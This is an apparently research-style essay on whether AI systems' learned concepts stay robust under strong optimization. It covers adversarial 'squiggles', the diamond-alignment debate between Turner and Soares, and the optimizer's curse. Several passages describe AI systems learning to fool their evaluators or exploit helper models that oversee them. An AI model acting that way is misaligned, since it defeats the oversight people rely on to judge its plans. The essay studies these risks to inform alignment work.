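The other difference, which both men accepted, is that people can judge almost perfectly whether a picture shows a face. It is very hard to make an image that looks like a face to people but isn't a picture of one, whereas it is easy to make a bad plan that looks good to them. If someone asks an AI to keep a diamond safe, a camera may still show what looks like the diamond in its case after a thief has swapped it for glass. An evaluator trained on people's judgments of such footage would learn what looks safe. Its concept of safety would be too broad even if it matched those judgments exactly, because they include the same mistake.

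Erdil also concluded that when a network is trained to generate faces, producing a good picture is the easiest way to satisfy the judge, but that with complicated actions, the network might more easily learn what convinces the judge than what the judge wants.

### The dispute about squiggles

In 2018 Yudkowsky set out his disagreement with Christiano about whether ordinary machine learning can produce robust concepts. Zack M. Davis's 2024 essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* quotes both men. Yudkowsky expected anything trained by gradient descent to have "weird squiggles", which are inputs outside the training data that look typical of that data but get the wrong answer. He did not expect anyone to have a competitive method without such flaws, or at least without any that a powerful intelligence could find, by the time people were trying to build human-level AI. He also denied that any realistic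 amount of extra computing power would remove them.

Yudkowsky's case is strongest where training does not require a network to learn the simple rule behind its data. Davis describes an experiment in which Gilmer and colleagues trained a network to separate points on two concentric spheres, with radii of 1 and 1.3, in a high-dimensional space. After a million examples, the network made no errors in ten million random tests. Yet it had learned an ellipsoid as its boundary, and along most axes the ellipsoid lay inside the inner sphere or outside the outer one. The network therefore misclassified some points on the spheres, although the tests never found them. A person would need far fewer examples to notice that every point lies at one of two distances from the center.

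Christiano thought that getting every slightly altered image right most likely just takes a bigger network and more data than getting most of them right. He expected adversarial training to work with a big enough network and enough data, and he asked whether Yudkowsky wanted to predict the opposite.

Davis leans towards Christiano. Gaziv and colleagues perturbed photographs in ways that misled both people and robust networks, and Davis takes this as a sign that researchers may be able to remove the squiggles, though perhaps only with a lot of computing power. A commenter on his essay added that scale also brings networks closer to people in how much they rely on shape. When an object's shape and texture conflict, people go by shape about 96% of the time, and a very large vision transformer did so 87% of the time. Size alone may not explain this, because the developers may have been trying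 to do well on that benchmark.

Later evidence doesn't settle the argument between Christiano and Yudkowsky. If the extrapolation by Bartoldson and colleagues is right, a conceivable amount of computing would be enough to match people, as Christiano expected. But the extrapolation covers only small perturbations of tiny photographs, while Yudkowsky's prediction covers anything a powerful intelligence could find. Searches that start from static still produce meaningless images that even the most robust networks tested classify with confidence.

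### Which attacks, and whose labels

I think the most serious objection to Davis's optimism is in the first comment on his essay. Adversarial training requires a list of the changes an attacker may make, such as changing each pixel by up to 8/255, and the correct label for every altered input. For photographs, engineers assume that a slightly altered picture of a paperclip still shows a paperclip. When the "attacker" is an AI looking for the best possible future, the list has to cover nearly every change, and there is no label for a future far from any that people have judged.

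The developers could ask people to judge such futures, but this would be slow and expensive because current methods need enormous numbers of examples. The commenter also sees a reason to doubt the human standard, since people's judgments might have squiggles too. The evidence the commenter cites is the experiment by Gaziv and colleagues, which also gives Davis hope about networks.

Another commenter suspects that many categories people care about have no neat boundary to learn. For example, a tiny change to a business plan can sometimes greatly change how profitable it is, so profitable and unprofitable plans may be mixed together at every scale. This rarely matters for ordinary plans, but it does when an adversary picks the plan. Davis replied that some function from plans to profits must exist, and that failing to approximate it is a limitation of the tools.

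Both can be true, since a function may exist but be too complex for any network to learn. I think it's an open question whether "a good outcome for people" is more like a sphere or more like a profitable business plan. It could also be a mixture, with large regions of clearly good and clearly bad outcomes and a complicated border between them. A system that stayed well inside the good region wouldn't need to learn the border accurately.

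### Wanting diamonds and wanting a high score

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, agrees that a capable system will fool any evaluator that it tries to fool. He wrote in 2022 that he was about 95% confident that nobody would train an evaluator secure against a system as intelligent as the evaluator itself. He also noted that simple goals don't make the problem easier, since an evaluator of plans for planting flowers or petting dogs seems about as easy to exploit as an evaluator of plans for a good future. He concludes that the problem is a design in which one part of a system tries to get high ratings from another part, and that developers should avoid this design instead of trying to perfect the evaluator.

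He illustrates this with a mother whose son has been misbehaving at school. In one version, she gets her son to care about doing whatever she would rate as hard work and good behaviour. As he gets smarter, he discovers flaws in her ratings. For example, she overrates any plan that involves spending time near the gym because she has a crush on the gym teacher. Eventually he finds that his model of her would give a rating of ten million to some meaningless scribble on a blackboard. In the other version, she gets him to care about working hard. He still rates his plans, but he doesn't want to find the plan with the highest rating. Scribbling on a blackboard isn't hard work, so he has no reason to do it.

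The number of options considered also matters. As with reward models, choosing the best-rated option favours options whose ratings are too high, an effect called the optimizer's curse. Suppose all plans are equally good and each rating has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The best-rated of three plans is then overrated by 0.85 on average, the best of 1,000 by about 3.2 and the best of a million by about 4.9. With errors like these, even a very wide search isn't much worse than a narrow one. A wide search becomes dangerous when a few plans are enormously overrated, as fooling images are. Turner thinks a sensible agent would consider a modest number of plans and decide what to think about next, so it would seldom come across the enormous errors.

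*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an analysis from FAR.AI, considers how likely a main AI system is to exploit a helper model that assists in training or overseeing it. Exploitation is more likely if the main system's training directly rewards a good rating from the helper, or if the main system understands its own situation. It is less likely if the main system's goal has little to do with the helper's output. The likelihood also depends on the main system's ability, including how much computing power it can use to find an exploit.

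Turner's argument is convincing about self-deception. An agent that wants paperclips has no reason to tamper with its own camera so that it sees paperclips everywhere, because it can predict that the tampering won't produce any. The argument is weaker when the agent's concept is too broad. If its concept of a paperclip includes specks of bent wire, the agent will predict that a plan to make specks will produce paperclips. A narrow search makes the agent less likely to think of the specks, but if it does think of them, nothing makes it reject them.

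Turner also accepts that someone could fool his second child by deliberately feeding him misleading information. The attacks on KataGo are an example of this.

### The diamond proposal

In *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, Turner describes how ordinary training might produce an AI that makes real diamonds. The AI starts by walking up to a diamond and moves on to simulated chess games and difficult mazes, always with a diamond and a reward at the end. He expects this training to produce "shards", learned influences on the AI's decisions that become active in particular situations, and he hopes a strong one will be about diamonds.

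Soares criticised the proposal in *contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*. He argued that training only about diamonds would produce an unintelligent robot, and that tasks hard enough to teach the AI to think would also give it goals related to thinking. Its diamond goal would probably split into several related ones, about things that glitter, stones cut in a certain style, or being close to a diamond. Once the AI was clever enough to reflect on its goals, the result would depend heavily on how it resolved conflicts among them. He expected that the universe that best satisfied this mixture of goals would be full of something other than diamond.

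Turner answered that the AI might acquire these other goals in addition to a diamond goal, so it wouldn't necessarily create a universe without diamonds. If a strong diamond shard still has influence when the AI settles its conflicts, that shard will weigh against any compromise that leads to no diamonds. He expects something like a trade among the shards, with different resources going to different goals. A commenter doubted that all shards would have equal influence, because those tied to planning, such as a drive for power, are likely to dominate the AI's reflection. The other shards would then be like a person's urge to eat ice cream, which the rest of the mind works around.

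Soares and Turner are partly talking about different tasks. Soares's institute posed the problem of building a system that definitely maximizes diamonds, because solving it would teach people how to aim an AI at a chosen target. Turner wants an AI that makes a lot of diamonds among other things, and he calls building a pure diamond maximizer extremely hard and unnatural. The difference matters for breadth because a pure maximizer needs a concept of diamond that is right at its highest-scoring point, while an AI that makes ordinary diamonds because it has always liked them needs one that is right about ordinary diamonds.

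### People as a test case

People are the only existing example of highly capable agents whose wants come from an outside selection process. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares use them as a warning. Evolution favoured a taste for sweet food because sugar supplied energy. Once people had the technology, they made sucralose, which tastes sweet but supplies practically no energy. In this report's terms, the category "sweet" was always broad enough to include sucralose, but that breadth caused no trouble while the environment contained nothing like it.

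A commenter on *contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer* saw people as a reason for hope, because evolution gave them a patchwork of drives, such as wanting sex and safe children, rather than a single goal of spreading their genes, and cleverer and richer people still have children. Another commenter replied that they have fewer, and that contraception and pets now satisfy some of the same drives. With fertility below replacement, the number of descendants tends towards zero over many generations. The first commenter pointed out that almost nobody in rich countries gives up having children for the sake of education, whereas MIRI expects an AI trained to care about people to end up not caring about them at all.

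The human case seems to support a middle position. People often eagerly satisfy old drives with new substitutes, yet most people with access to the substitutes also keep some of the original. But people have many drives, which are easily satisfied, and no one searches for the state of the world that most satisfies one of them. An AI that did so would put its concepts to a much harder test.

### What a classifier lacks and an agent may have

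A classifier gets one image and has no information about what the object does. An agent that makes plans needs a model of causes, and its concept of a paperclip could include holding paper together. Specks of bent wire can't do this, so an agent that predicts their behaviour has a reason to score them low. An object would have to pass tests of shape, material and use all together to fool such an agent, which seems considerably harder than fooling a classifier with a picture.

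A model of causes corrects a bad evaluation only if the agent looks far enough ahead to reach the consequence that exposes it. KataGo's search applies the exact rules of Go, so it can work out the result of any sequence of moves correctly. KataGo still misevaluated circular groups, because its search stopped before the capture and relied on its network's evaluation of the position it had reached.

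The agent's predictions can also be wrong, and a wide search through plans will favour those whose results it predicts too optimistically. The agent can detect these errors by observing what happens, a check that was never applied to fooling images. If it expected a plan to fill a warehouse with paperclips and the warehouse turns out to be empty, it can notice and improve its model. It gets no such correction if the warehouse is full of specks and its concept of a paperclip includes them.

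An agent may also have a model of its own errors. That model could include the facts that its concept came from photographs, that networks like it often assign high confidence to nonsense, and that a plan with an extremely high score is more likely to be a mistake than to be exceptionally good. The agent could then discount the score or ask someone. Turner quotes the standard reply that the discount depends on the agent's estimates of its own errors, and that a very wide search will find the flaws in those estimates too.

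A deeper difficulty is that what counts as an error depends on the agent's goal. If the goal is to make what people mean by "paperclip", then people's rejection of the specks is evidence that the agent's score is wrong. If the goal is to make whatever its concept happens to include, their rejection is evidence only that people and the agent want different things. Several participants in the faces debate insisted that the main worry had always been that an advanced AI would understand perfectly well what people value and would not care. A good model of its own errors helps an agent only if it already has the right kind of goal, and experiments on classifiers can't show how to give it one.

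An agent is also more constrained than a search over images. The search can set each pixel to any value, but an agent has to work through machines, money and other people, so many of the states that score highest under its concept may be impossible to build or far too expensive. This protects people much better against some mistakes than others. The firm's system probably couldn't rearrange a city into the pattern that scores highest under its concept of a good outcome, but a machine that bends wire can make specks as easily as paperclips, and with less wire.
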